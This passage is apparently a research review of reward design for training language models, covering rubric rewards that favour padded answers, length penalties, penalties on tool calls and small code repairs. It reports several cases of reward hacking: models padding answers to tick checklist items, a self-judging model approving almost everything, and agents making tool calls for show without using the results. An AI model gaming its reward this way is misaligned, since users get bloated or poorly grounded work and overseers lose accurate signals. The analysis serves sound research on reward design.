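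Many checklists also give each criterion a weight, and some include things to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

### Twenty points against five

Suppose a question about a sprained ankle has a checklist of eight equally weighted facts. A short answer makes five statements, all on the checklist, and earns 5/8, or 0.625. A long answer makes 20 statements, of which seven are on the checklist and 13 are repeats, tangents and a few errors. It earns 7/8, or 0.875. If half the group writes each kind of answer, the long ones have an advantage of +0.125 and the short ones −0.125, before any rescaling. The 13 extra statements don't lower the long answer's score unless a criterion penalizes one of them.

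Few checklist criteria reward an answer for what it leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a widely used training set whose checklists were written by language models. They found that 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that reward accuracy or the absence of something unwanted. They point out that a checklist writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way in which it could be bloated, tangential or subtly false.

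They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the medical checklists, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of verdicts. Answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model met more of the criteria that reward including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that reward leaving something out. Disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it graded without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

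The second comparison is somewhat biased, because the instructions for grading without a checklist were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. The errors were real, but they seem to come mostly from the number of claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but did not have a higher error rate per claim.

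### Judges that favour length

Such a checklist would reward bloat even with a perfect judge, and an imperfect judge makes the problem worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge often accepted half of a two-part criterion, or a mention of the right topic in place of the required claim. A long answer covers more topics, so it probably benefits from more of these mistakes. Training can fail more completely when a model judges its own answers. In one such run by Dash and colleagues, the model learned to approve almost everything, and its real score on following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

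Some judges also prefer longer text for its own sake, which is called verbosity bias. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and ordinary chat requests. A reward model, rather than a checklist, gave each chat answer one overall score from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the written reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

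Zeng and colleagues added two length penalties for chat requests. The first starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum at 2,048. The second applies to any answer over 1,024 tokens. With both penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, and answers stayed shorter than before. The comparison covers only length, so it does not show that the answers improved.

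A model can avoid the first penalty by padding its reasoning, which penalties on reasoning tokens are meant to prevent. Something like this may have happened when Zeng and colleagues trained on chat requests alone. Despite the penalties, both reasoning and answers lengthened sharply after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at about 150. When they mixed in problems with checkable answers, the lengths grew only gradually.

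### Ever more emotion words

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small and unusually clear case of the same incentive. Its model takes a video clip and names the person's emotions without a fixed list of labels. The scorer merges synonyms and related emotions into groups and compares the model's groups with those of human annotators. It then computes an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's groups that are right) and recall (the share of the annotators' groups that the model found). During training, the model began to produce long lists of emotion words.

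The reward included precision, but it didn't penalize near-synonyms because they were merged into one group, so adding "joyful" after "happy" didn't count as another prediction. F1 also rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. With t correct groups, m predicted and n true, F1 equals 2t ÷ (m + n), so one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.68, roughly what the trained model reached, a guess with a 35% chance of being right raises the expected score.

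Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward when the model lists more words than the annotators did. The table gives the value of each penalty when the model lists six words and the annotators listed three.

| Penalty (m words listed, n true) | Six words against three | Test score | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 | Yes |
| log n ÷ log m | 0.61 | 68.05 | No |
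| n ÷ m | 0.50 | 67.79 | No |
| 1 ÷ (m − n + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | No |

Every penalty ended the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than one point, which is small compared with the gain of about six points over the earlier model without reinforcement learning. The penalised versions averaged between 67.7 and 68.1 over three runs each, so the shape of the penalty hardly affected the score. Lian and colleagues reject the harshest penalty because it degraded the reward during training. The logarithmic penalty is also flawed, because log n is zero when the annotators used a single word, and a second word then cancels the entire reward.

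### Making surplus content cost something

The penalties on emotion words work because a list has a natural right length, which an essay lacks. The simplest alternative is a negative criterion, such as "contains no padding". *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several other remedies on RubricHub's medical prompts. Each run trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a different reward, and a stronger model compared its answers with its answers from before training.

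| Reward | Checklist met | Sentences both needed and correct | Characters | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | n/a |
| Share of checklist met | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Same, plus two general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Same, with heavier negative criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Overall preference over the original's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
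| Coverage and precision, need judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% |
| Coverage and precision, need derived from the checklist | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Negative criteria barely helped, probably because each one has little effect on the reward. RubricHub's medical checklists average about 26 criteria. With equal weights, failing one general criterion against padding lowers the reward by about 1/28, and padding that happens to meet two additional criteria more than makes up for that loss. The 9,195-character figure may understate the problem, because the run capped outputs at 2,000 tokens and answers of that length must have been close to the cap.

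Rewarding precision worked much better. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and divide one credit per criterion equally among the sentences that help meet it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as needed if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the grader. Precision is the share of sentences that are needed and correct, and the reward combines it with coverage in an F-score. A version that gives coverage somewhat more weight met 35.8% of the checklist, the same as the plain reward, with answers less than half as long.

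The advantage of deriving need from the checklist is less certain. Under a different set of judging instructions, the two precision rewards were preferred almost equally often, at 84.6% and 84.8%. Deriving need this way also means that a useful sentence counts as padding if it covers something the checklist mistakenly omits. Because the reward is an F-score, it still encourages guesses that have well below a 50% chance of being useful.

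In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make checklists harder to exploit without adding a penalty. They left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick is rewarded every time. On science questions, a stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% with all of them. The score still fell by about 16 points from its peak, compared with about 21 without the change. Random omission can't remove the incentive to cover everything, because an answer that makes 20 separate points also does well on half the checklist.

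### Adjusting the score for length

*HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has more than 48,000 criteria. An answer earns points for desired content and loses them for undesired content, but the original scoring ignores length. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, adjusts for it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

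A 2,000-character answer loses no points, and each further 1,000 characters lowers the score by about three points out of 100. On HealthBench Professional, this adjustment lowered Claude Opus 5 from 67.9 to 57.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 62.4 to 59.1, which reversed their ranking. These drops imply that their answers averaged about 5,500 and 3,100 characters, respectively.

This works as a correction to a benchmark but would be risky as a reward. An empty answer, the null action, meets no criteria but still gets 0.059 for being 2,000 characters under the limit. At the higher rate that the KMed report applies to the hardest HealthBench questions, it gets 0.157. A short, dangerous answer would benefit in the same way. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prevents this with a gate that keeps any answer containing a safety-critical error at zero,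 however short it is.

When the score is multiplied by a length factor, an empty answer still gets zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* uses the same rescaling by relative length for chat as for reasoning, with rewards from a model trained on human preferences. Ordinary training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled the length of its answers from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, the model scored 92.8 and its answers were 1,178 tokens long. For a smaller model, ordinary training lowered the score on a second benchmark from 40.1 to 33.9, while rescaling raised it to 44.1.

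Rescoring the two answers about the sprained ankle shows how much these remedies differ in strength. The rescoring assumes that each point takes 200 characters, each kind of answer makes up half the group, and every surplus point counts as unneeded.

| Reward | Five points | Twenty points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checklist met | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| With one added criterion against padding | 0.67 | 0.78 |
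| HealthBench Professional's adjustment | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Rescaled by relative length | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| F1 of coverage and precision | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Only the precision reward scores the short answer higher. If the long answer met six criteria instead of seven, rescaling would also score the short one higher, but HealthBench Professional's adjustment would not.

### When the extra length is useful

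An answer that covers seven needed facts is in one respect better than one that covers five, and a patient might gladly read more to get them. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models for medical questions, gives some support to this objection. Among the system's 525 answers to HealthBench Professional, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out required details. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Reaching 2,000 characters seems to improve the score a great deal and adding another 2,000 very little, although the groups cover different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

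Length adjustment roughly divides a gain between content and length. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points while its answers grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points. Mahmoud and colleagues' model improved from 21.2% to 30.8% on HealthBench as its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Adjusting for length at HealthBench Professional's rate leaves about 5.6 of those 9.6 points. Physicians wrote these criteria and the model never trained on them, so some of the added text must have been content that physicians wanted. Even so, when the panel graded without the checklist, it rated the longer answers slightly worse overall, at 4.41 against 4.64.

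But the adjustment penalizes a drug dose at the same rate as a repeated disclaimer. Deleting text and grading the rest is a more direct way to measure padding. Ryu and colleagues took 40 answers from the untrained model, 723 sentences in all, and removed the least needed sentences first. The share of checklist items met hardly fell until about 40% of the sentences were gone. This is good evidence of padding, though the test can't detect the loss of anything the checklist omits.

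The chat experiment avoids that limitation because it compares two trained models on benchmarks that don't use the training reward. The model with answers half as long scored as well or better, so most of the length added by ordinary training was probably padding. However, language models did the grading in nearly all of this work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's judgments with those of medical experts on individual criteria, but not on which of two whole answers the experts would prefer to receive.

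## Rewards for fewer tool calls

A tool call is a short structured request that a model writes in the middle of its output, with the name of a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the search, program or bank transfer and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then makes another call or gives its answer. Each result stays in the input and the model processes it again at every later turn, so a needless early search adds computation to every later step.

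A reward for the final answer doesn't penalize needless tool calls, just as it doesn't penalize padded reasoning. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 221 runs by two open-weight models on GAIA, a test of long research tasks that require several tools. It flagged at least one call in 82.8% of the runs that the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighbouring call, and it classed 68% of all calls as removable. The larger open-weight model was barely better at avoiding needless calls than the smaller one.

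The number of tool calls sometimes falls during training. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which trained a model to use image tools, the average fell from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12, and the paper describes the penalty on unnecessary calls as only implicit. Presumably those tools rarely changed the answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer before each call made fewer calls, succeeded with more than 70% of them and performed better overall.

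Prompting models to make fewer tool calls has little effect. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), models told to use tools "only if necessary" behave almost exactly like models given a neutral instruction. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt, a 9-billion-parameter model made slightly more calls (8.50, up from 8.26) and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%.

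### Scaling the reward for a correct answer

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by an efficiency factor. Let m be the number of calls in an attempt and n the fewest calls that have so far produced a correct answer to the same question. For group-relative training, when n is above zero, their formula simplifies to

efficiency = sin(π × m ÷ (m + n))

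This is 1 when m equals n, 0.87 when m is twice n and 0.71 when it is three times n. If some attempt has answered correctly without any tools, n is zero and the formula becomes

efficiency = cos(π × m ÷ (2m + c))

where c is the maximum number of calls allowed. With c at 4, an attempt with no calls earns 1, one call earns 0.87 and two calls earn 0.71.

Multiplying the correctness reward by the tool-use reward gives a wrong answer 0 however few calls the model made. When Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead, the model raised its reward by calling fewer tools without getting the answer right. Multiplying doesn't fully prevent this if the correctness reward includes a bonus for proper formatting, because a wrong but well-formatted answer then gets a higher reward the fewer tools the model used. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a wrong answer may as well use few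 calls. But on a question that the model cannot yet solve, giving up the search becomes the easiest way to raise its reward.

With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions with a search engine went from 3.28 calls per question to 1.04 on one test, while its accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%). A 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way went from 1.74 calls to 1.01, but its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. Wang and colleagues emphasise correct answers per call, which rose by 51% for the smaller model even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

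Other evidence on accuracy is mixed and fairly limited. *AdaTIR* (2026) criticises the method for a 14.2% drop in accuracy on competition mathematics. This appears to be the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% that Wang and colleagues report for their smallest model, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added the same efficiency term to a reward for checking scientific claims. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two tests.

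Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue against combining accuracy and a penalty for tool calls in a single summed reward. If the penalty is large, the model stops using tools it needs. If it is small, differences in accuracy account for most of the group's standard deviation, and the penalty has almost no effect once rewards are divided by it. The objection to small penalties holds only for groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. When every answer is correct, even a tiny penalty has its full effect, as with length penalties.

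Their own method calculates two advantages. The first compares accuracy across the whole group. The second compares only the correct attempts with one another, using

tool reward = 1 ÷ (calls + 1)

and enters the update with a weight of 0.15. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct and make 0, 1, 1 and 3 calls. Each has an accuracy advantage of about +1. The tool term adds 0.24 for the attempt without calls and subtracts 0.17 for the one with three, so training still reinforces all four.

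The rate of tool use fell from 98% under ordinary training to 2%, and accuracy on a set of chart questions rose from 51.0% to 54.1%. At a weight of 0.20, accuracy was 51.5%. At the 2% rate, the agent had almost stopped using tools, which is harmless only if the questions seldom need them.

### Allowing a budget

A designer who knows roughly how many calls a task needs can charge for the excess alone. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models on 20 simulated services, including a bank, an email account and a file system. Most of their training tasks come with a reference list of calls, from which they set a budget:

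budget = reference calls + half as many again, rounded up

penalty = 0.5 × max(0, calls − budget) ÷ budget

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. An agent that makes 12 calls incurs a penalty of 0.5, weighted by 0.15, so it loses only 0.075 out of a possible total of 1.3. Completing one more of the four reference steps earns 0.125, so the agent still gains if six calls beyond the budget complete one missing step. A separate term, which rewards the share of calls whose tool appears in the reference, probably restrains the agent more. If eight of the 12 calls use tools outside the reference, the agent loses 0.133.

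The slack in the budget seems to matter. When Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained one model with a budget equal to the reference count, its scores on two benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 22.4 and from 28.6 to 25.5. Both scores were lower than with no penalty on excess calls, which gave 25.0 and 28.5. On a third benchmark, the tight budget did slightly better than either alternative. These differences may partly be noise, since the first score also fell by 6.4 points when the team generated the training data with another model, which should have made little difference.

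Ye and colleagues also fix a budget before training. A language model reduces a recorded successful run to its essential steps, whose number becomes the budget, and lists the evidence that the agent should find. For a correct answer the reward is

reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

u = calls ÷ budget + share of the evidence missed

Here tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, γ sets how steeply the reward falls, and a repeated call counts twice. Agents can earn more than 1 by staying under the budget, but only if they find the evidence. An agent that guesses correctly without calling any tools has missed all the evidence, so u is 1 and it earns the same as an agent that found all the evidence and used the whole budget.

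With this reward, a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on GAIA rose from 51.3% to 57.4%, and its calls fell from 10.66 to 5.20. In the 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the saving came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit and nearly always ended in a wrong answer. The judge classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats but 21% as necessary. The loss of necessary calls was more visible on simpler questions, which had fewer needless calls to remove. On one such test, the same model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

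### Precision against a reference chain

If the designer has the full reference chain, meaning the recorded sequence of calls with their arguments, the reward can check which calls the agent made as well as how many. It can use recall alone, here the share of the reference calls that the agent made, or an F1 score that also counts precision, the share of the agent's calls that match the reference:

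F1 = 2 × matched calls ÷ (calls made + reference calls)

If a task requires a chain of three calls, an agent that makes those three and 15 others has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. Its agent answers chemistry questions by calling calculators and databases, and each question has a reference chain of two to six calls, 3.15 on average. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards, for 100 steps each, and tested each trained model on 200 questions. They did not show the model worked examples first, because that training could have masked a fault in the reward. In the two runs below, a call matched only if both its tool and its arguments agreed with the reference.

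| Reward | Calls per question | Repeated calls | Tool precision | Tool recall | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 18.33 | 49.6% | 19.70% | 98.25% | 97.0% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 94.33% | 89.98% | 0.0% |

Neither reward depends on the final answer. Under recall alone, one more call might match and can't lower the reward, so the agent never has a reason to stop. Under F1, every unmatched call lowers the reward, so the agent does best by stopping when there is nothing left to match. With two other rewards that include a precision term, the agent averaged 3.13 and 3.16 calls, and again every run ended with an answer. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

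However, the average of 18.33 calls per question doesn't fit the stated limit. Dariani and colleagues give the limit as 16 turns in one place and 16 calls in another, and they instruct the agent to make exactly one call per turn. A strict cap on calls would make an average above 16 impossible, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Their precision and recall imply a lower average. If the agent matched 98.25% of the 3.15 reference calls per question, and these matches made up 19.70% of its scored calls, then the scorer counted about 15.7 calls per question, which is within the limit but still five times the reference average. The other 2.6 calls may have been malformed, or extra calls within a turn, that the scorer discarded.

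Precision and recall do not work when the correct number of calls is zero, because the reference chain is empty. Abdelaziz and colleagues use a separate rule for these cases, which make up 1,122 of their 13,517 training examples. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise. All four of their models improved by 0.5 to 15 points on test tasks where a needed function was missing, but the team did not test how much of this came from the zero-call examples. The reward does not depend on what the agent writes instead of a call, so an invented answer scores as high as an admission that no tool fits. The same problem arises for patches when a task needs no code change.

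### When the model stops calling tools

Models can also learn to stop calling tools almost entirely. Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes with Wang and colleagues' reward. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, dropped to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300, while the two smaller ones kept using tools.

The formula may explain how this happens. The value n, the fewest calls that have led to a correct answer so far, can fall but never rise. Suppose an agent needs two searches to answer a question reliably. Two searches earn the full reward at first, but if the agent once guesses correctly without searching, n drops to zero and two searches earn 0.71 from then on. A larger model can answer more questions from memory, which may be why only the largest one collapsed. Once all the attempts in a group make no calls, the agent can no longer learn that a search would have helped.

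Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty early in training can discourage a model from trying tools, so it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. This is plausible, but they do not test it, and the collapse that Ye and colleagues measured came late in training.

Chen and colleagues do not delay the penalty until a set step. They tie it to the group's pass rate:

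reward = correctness × (1 − pass rate + pass rate × efficiency)

efficiency = exp(−(calls − fewest calls in any correct attempt))

A correct attempt that makes two calls more than necessary earns 0.89 when 2 of the 16 attempts are correct, but 0.24 when 14 are correct. The penalty therefore grows as the model answers a question correctly more often, much like the difficulty gates on reasoning length. Chen and colleagues also force at least two of the 16 attempts to work without tools, so that each group contains some evidence of whether the question requires them. A badly formatted output earns −1 before the multiplication, so surplus calls reduce its penalty, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

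The table compares correct attempts at a question that requires two calls. It assumes that half the group is correct, that the agent may make at most four calls, that the attempts find all the evidence, and that Ye and colleagues' γ is 1. The last column gives the reward for two calls after another attempt has guessed correctly without tools.

| Reward, as a share of the reward for two calls | Two calls | Four calls | Two calls, after a lucky guess |
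|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues, budget penalty only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Dariani and colleagues, F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A lucky guess changes the reward for properly worked attempts only if the standard for the number of tool calls comes from the agent's own attempts. Chen and colleagues' gate reduces this effect on hard questions. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, an attempt that makes two calls would still earn 0.89 after the guess.

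Chen and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks, their method beat ordinary group-relative training by a relative 7% to 10% on three models, with 18% to 25% fewer calls. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from about 54 to 58. Its average number of calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 on factual questions but rose slightly on mathematics, from 0.96 to 0.99. The penalty did help, since removing it from their method raised calls on one factual test from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the F1 score of the answers from 54.1 to 51.2. But they did not compare their method with an equally strong penalty that ignores the pass rate, or with Wang and colleagues' reward, so it remains unclear whether making the penalty depend on the pass rate prevents tool avoidance.

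Ye and colleagues guard against collapse by adding a recorded successful run to each group. When none of the agent's attempts finds any evidence, this run raises the group's average reward, so failed attempts without tools get a negative advantage. Tool calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes, but the team did not test the effect of the recorded run separately. They tested removing the penalty for missing evidence only in the 9-billion-parameter model, which had not collapsed even under Wang and colleagues' reward.

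### Calls made for show

An agent can also search, receive several documents, and then write the answer it would have given without them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking, which they define as earning a high reward for well-formed calls and correct answers while the reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. One sign is that the agent settles on a single tool or a fixed pattern of calls whatever the question. Another is that the answer stays the same when the retrieved text is meaningfully changed. They limit the problem to retrieval, because the effect of running code is usually visible in the result.

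A penalty per call would discourage these searches, since they do not raise the chance of a correct answer, but the agent would still answer from memory, so its answers would be no better grounded. Ma and colleagues instead reward the use of evidence. The software gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each call, the agent must declare whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it relies on. A step scores +1 if the declaration is well-formed and consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. The trainer averages these scores over the run.

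An agent can easily earn this citation reward without using any evidence. It gets +1 for making a pointless search and declaring the result unhelpful, but 0 for answering directly. On its own, the reward would therefore encourage needless tool calls.

A second reward tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. The trainer degrades the passages that the agent called helpful and measures how far the probability of the word "yes" falls. The agent earns 0.6 if it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and nothing if it stays at 0.9. This reward is harder to fake, but it tests the agent's verdict on the evidence and not the answer, so a third reward checks that the final answer agrees with the cited passages.

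### Other routes and dangerous calls

A reference chain records one way to solve a task. In the chemistry benchmark, an agent can find a compound's molecular weight by looking up its database number and then requesting the weight for that number, or by using another tool to calculate the weight from the chemical formula. If the reference contains the lookup, the calculation matches nothing and scores zero. This is less of a problem in the benchmark because its questions often specify the method, for example by asking for the database number first, but ordinary users seldom do that.

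The F1 reward also penalizes recovery from mistakes. In one run reported by Dariani and colleagues, the agent misspells an argument name, reads the error message and repeats the call correctly. If the reference has three calls, the agent's four calls give an F1 of 0.86. The agent still has a strong incentive to repair the error, because both later calls need the result and continuing without it would score far lower.

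Matching the chain more closely doesn't guarantee better answers either. Dariani and colleagues trained two models on worked examples and then with the F1 reward. The second stage improved the match with the reference in both models, but the share of correct answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5% in one and fell from 69.5% to 64.0% in the other. The worked examples had taught the models to write a complete answer, and the F1 reward did nothing to preserve that skill.

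A budget limits only the number of calls, so it allows other routes, but it gives a harmless search the same weight as a deletion. In Abdelaziz and colleagues' file system, listing a folder and deleting a file each use one call. The deletion may be the task itself, while the listing is a precaution that seldom changes the outcome, so a penalty per call mainly discourages the listing. Weighing actions by their consequences requires measuring how much each one changes the world, which impact penalties for agents attempt to do.

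A budget that allows extra calls can leave a harmful call unpenalized. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a balance and then transfer some money. The reference has two calls, so the budget is three. If the agent makes the transfer twice and the account holds enough money, every call executes without error, every tool it uses appears in the reference, both steps are complete and the agent is within its budget. It therefore earns the same reward as an agent that made the transfer once.

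## Rewards for small code repairs

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60 to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both versions pass all five of the task's tests, so a reward based on those tests would be the same for both. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 frontier models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

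Over-editing means fixing a fault correctly while changing more code than the fix requires. A reviewer has to read the extra lines before merging them, and the tests may not cover what those lines do.

### Measuring the excess

Measuring over-editing requires knowing how small the repair could have been, which is usually unclear for a real bug. Zhu and colleagues therefore made the bugs themselves. They took 400 Python problems with working solutions and tests, and used a program to put one or two small faults into each solution, for example by changing < to <=, shifting a list index by one or removing a check for an edge case. They kept an altered solution only if it failed the tests. The reference repairs undo these faults. Half change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

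The excess edit distance compares the model's repair with the reference:

excess = distance(broken program, model's repair) − distance(broken program, reference repair)

The distance between two programs is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer program. Comments and formatting don't count. If one token in a 100-token function is wrong, the reference repair has a distance of 0.01. A model that corrects the token and adds 60 others has a distance of 61/160, or 0.38, which is an excess of 0.37 over the reference. The distance can't exceed 1, so each further token adds less to it. Adding 120 tokens raises the excess only to 0.54.

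To check this measure, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. The majority found the repair with less excess easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Added cognitive complexity, a second measure that counts extra branches and nesting, matched the majority's choice in only about 70% of cases.

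A fault can have several sound fixes, so a large repair isn't necessarily wasteful. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess and found needless edits in 79, valid alternative fixes in 17 and unclear cases in 4. Needless edits made up 82.3% of the 96 clear cases. Penalizing excess during training also penalizes valid alternatives, which made up the other 17.7%.

Models don't seem to need large repairs to fix code well. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the tests on 91.8% of the problems with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 passed on 80.8% with an average excess of 0.30. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort did worse on both measures, at 71.3% and 0.44.

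### Defensive code

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 530 passing repairs from five frontier models into categories. Each repair had an excess of at least 0.5 and could belong to more than one category.

| What the repair added or changed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Handling for JSON text, lists and non-finite numbers |
| The way data flows through the function | 63.2% | Dictionaries and loops in place of a simple count |
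| Outputs or side effects | 34.7% | One JSON array in place of one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | Scatter points, mean lines, a legend and a grid in a plot |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | A hard-coded list of common words |

Without GPT-5.5's own repairs, the share with defensive checks falls to 53.0%, and rewritten data flow becomes the most common category at 69.7%. The repairs that changed outputs may do harm. For example, a program that reads the file one record at a time would probably fail on a single JSON array, but the tests didn't detect the difference.

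Defensive checks are harder to judge. Like security repairs, they often don't change the test results, though they can raise the reward in training if some tests include unusual inputs. Whether a user wants a check depends on where the input comes from. A check may prevent a crash in a function that receives data from strangers. But if the function's only caller has already validated the data, the check just adds code to read, and a fallback value can hide a fault that a crash would have revealed. The annotator who judged the 100 large repairs had no callers to examine because the functions were isolated.

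Sometimes a repair consists entirely of defensive code. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance that fixes warnings from a linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. In one case, a scheduler ran its main loop in a background task, where any crash would have brought down the whole scheduler, so the model added a crash handler. In another, the code assumed that a value had a certain type and would have crashed if it didn't, so the model added a type check. The linter's rules required both precautions, so they weren't needless.

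An instruction can also supply the missing information. Zhu and colleagues' standard prompt ended "Fix and complete my function", which may invite additions. When they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. The pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, so the surplus code had not been helping the models pass. Prompting works much better here than for tool calls, but it doesn't remove the differences between models. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort still had an excess of 0.16, about twice what Opus 4.7 had without it.

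### A reward that can prefer a broken repair

To train the habit into a model, Zhu and colleagues put faults into 4,141 programming solutions, between one and ten in each, and had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt each repair 16 times. The reward was

reward = 0.1 − excess if the repair passes the tests, −0.2 if it fails

A passing repair with no excess earns 0.1. At an excess of 0.3 it earns −0.2, the same as a failure, and beyond that it earns less, as Zhu and colleagues themselves point out. If one attempt in a group of 16 passes with an excess of 0.4 and the others fail, the group average is about −0.206. The working repair then has an advantage of −0.094 and each failed one has +0.006, so training discourages the only repair that worked. Returning the broken program unchanged also earns −0.2, which is more than the working repair earns.

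The reward also makes small amounts of excess expensive. If a repair passes with probability p and has excess e when it passes, then

expected reward = p × (0.3 − e) − 0.2

A repair with no excess and a 60% chance of passing is therefore worth as much as one with an excess of 0.1 and a 90% chance. In a 100-token function, an excess of 0.1 is about 11 added tokens, or roughly one line of code. Few users would accept a chance of passing that is 30 percentage points lower to avoid one extra line.

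This reward is defensible on Zhu and colleagues' training data, where every program has a small repair and a large one means that the model missed it. It would be a poor choice for real repositories, where the fix may need restructuring and an overlong repair that works is usually more useful than one that doesn't. Large repairs do need more careful review, because they can hide new faults behind passing tests, whereas a failed test at least warns the developer. But that risk hardly justifies teaching a model to prefer broken repairs. A weight of 0.3 on the excess would also have avoided the reversal, because the excess is always below 1 and every passing repair would therefore have scored above every failure.

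The reversal did no visible damage in the experiment, presumably because it seldom applied. When the team trained the same model for correctness alone, its passing repairs had an average excess of 0.19, well under the threshold. The reversal would have applied very often to a model like GPT-5, which had an average of 0.44.

### What the training changed

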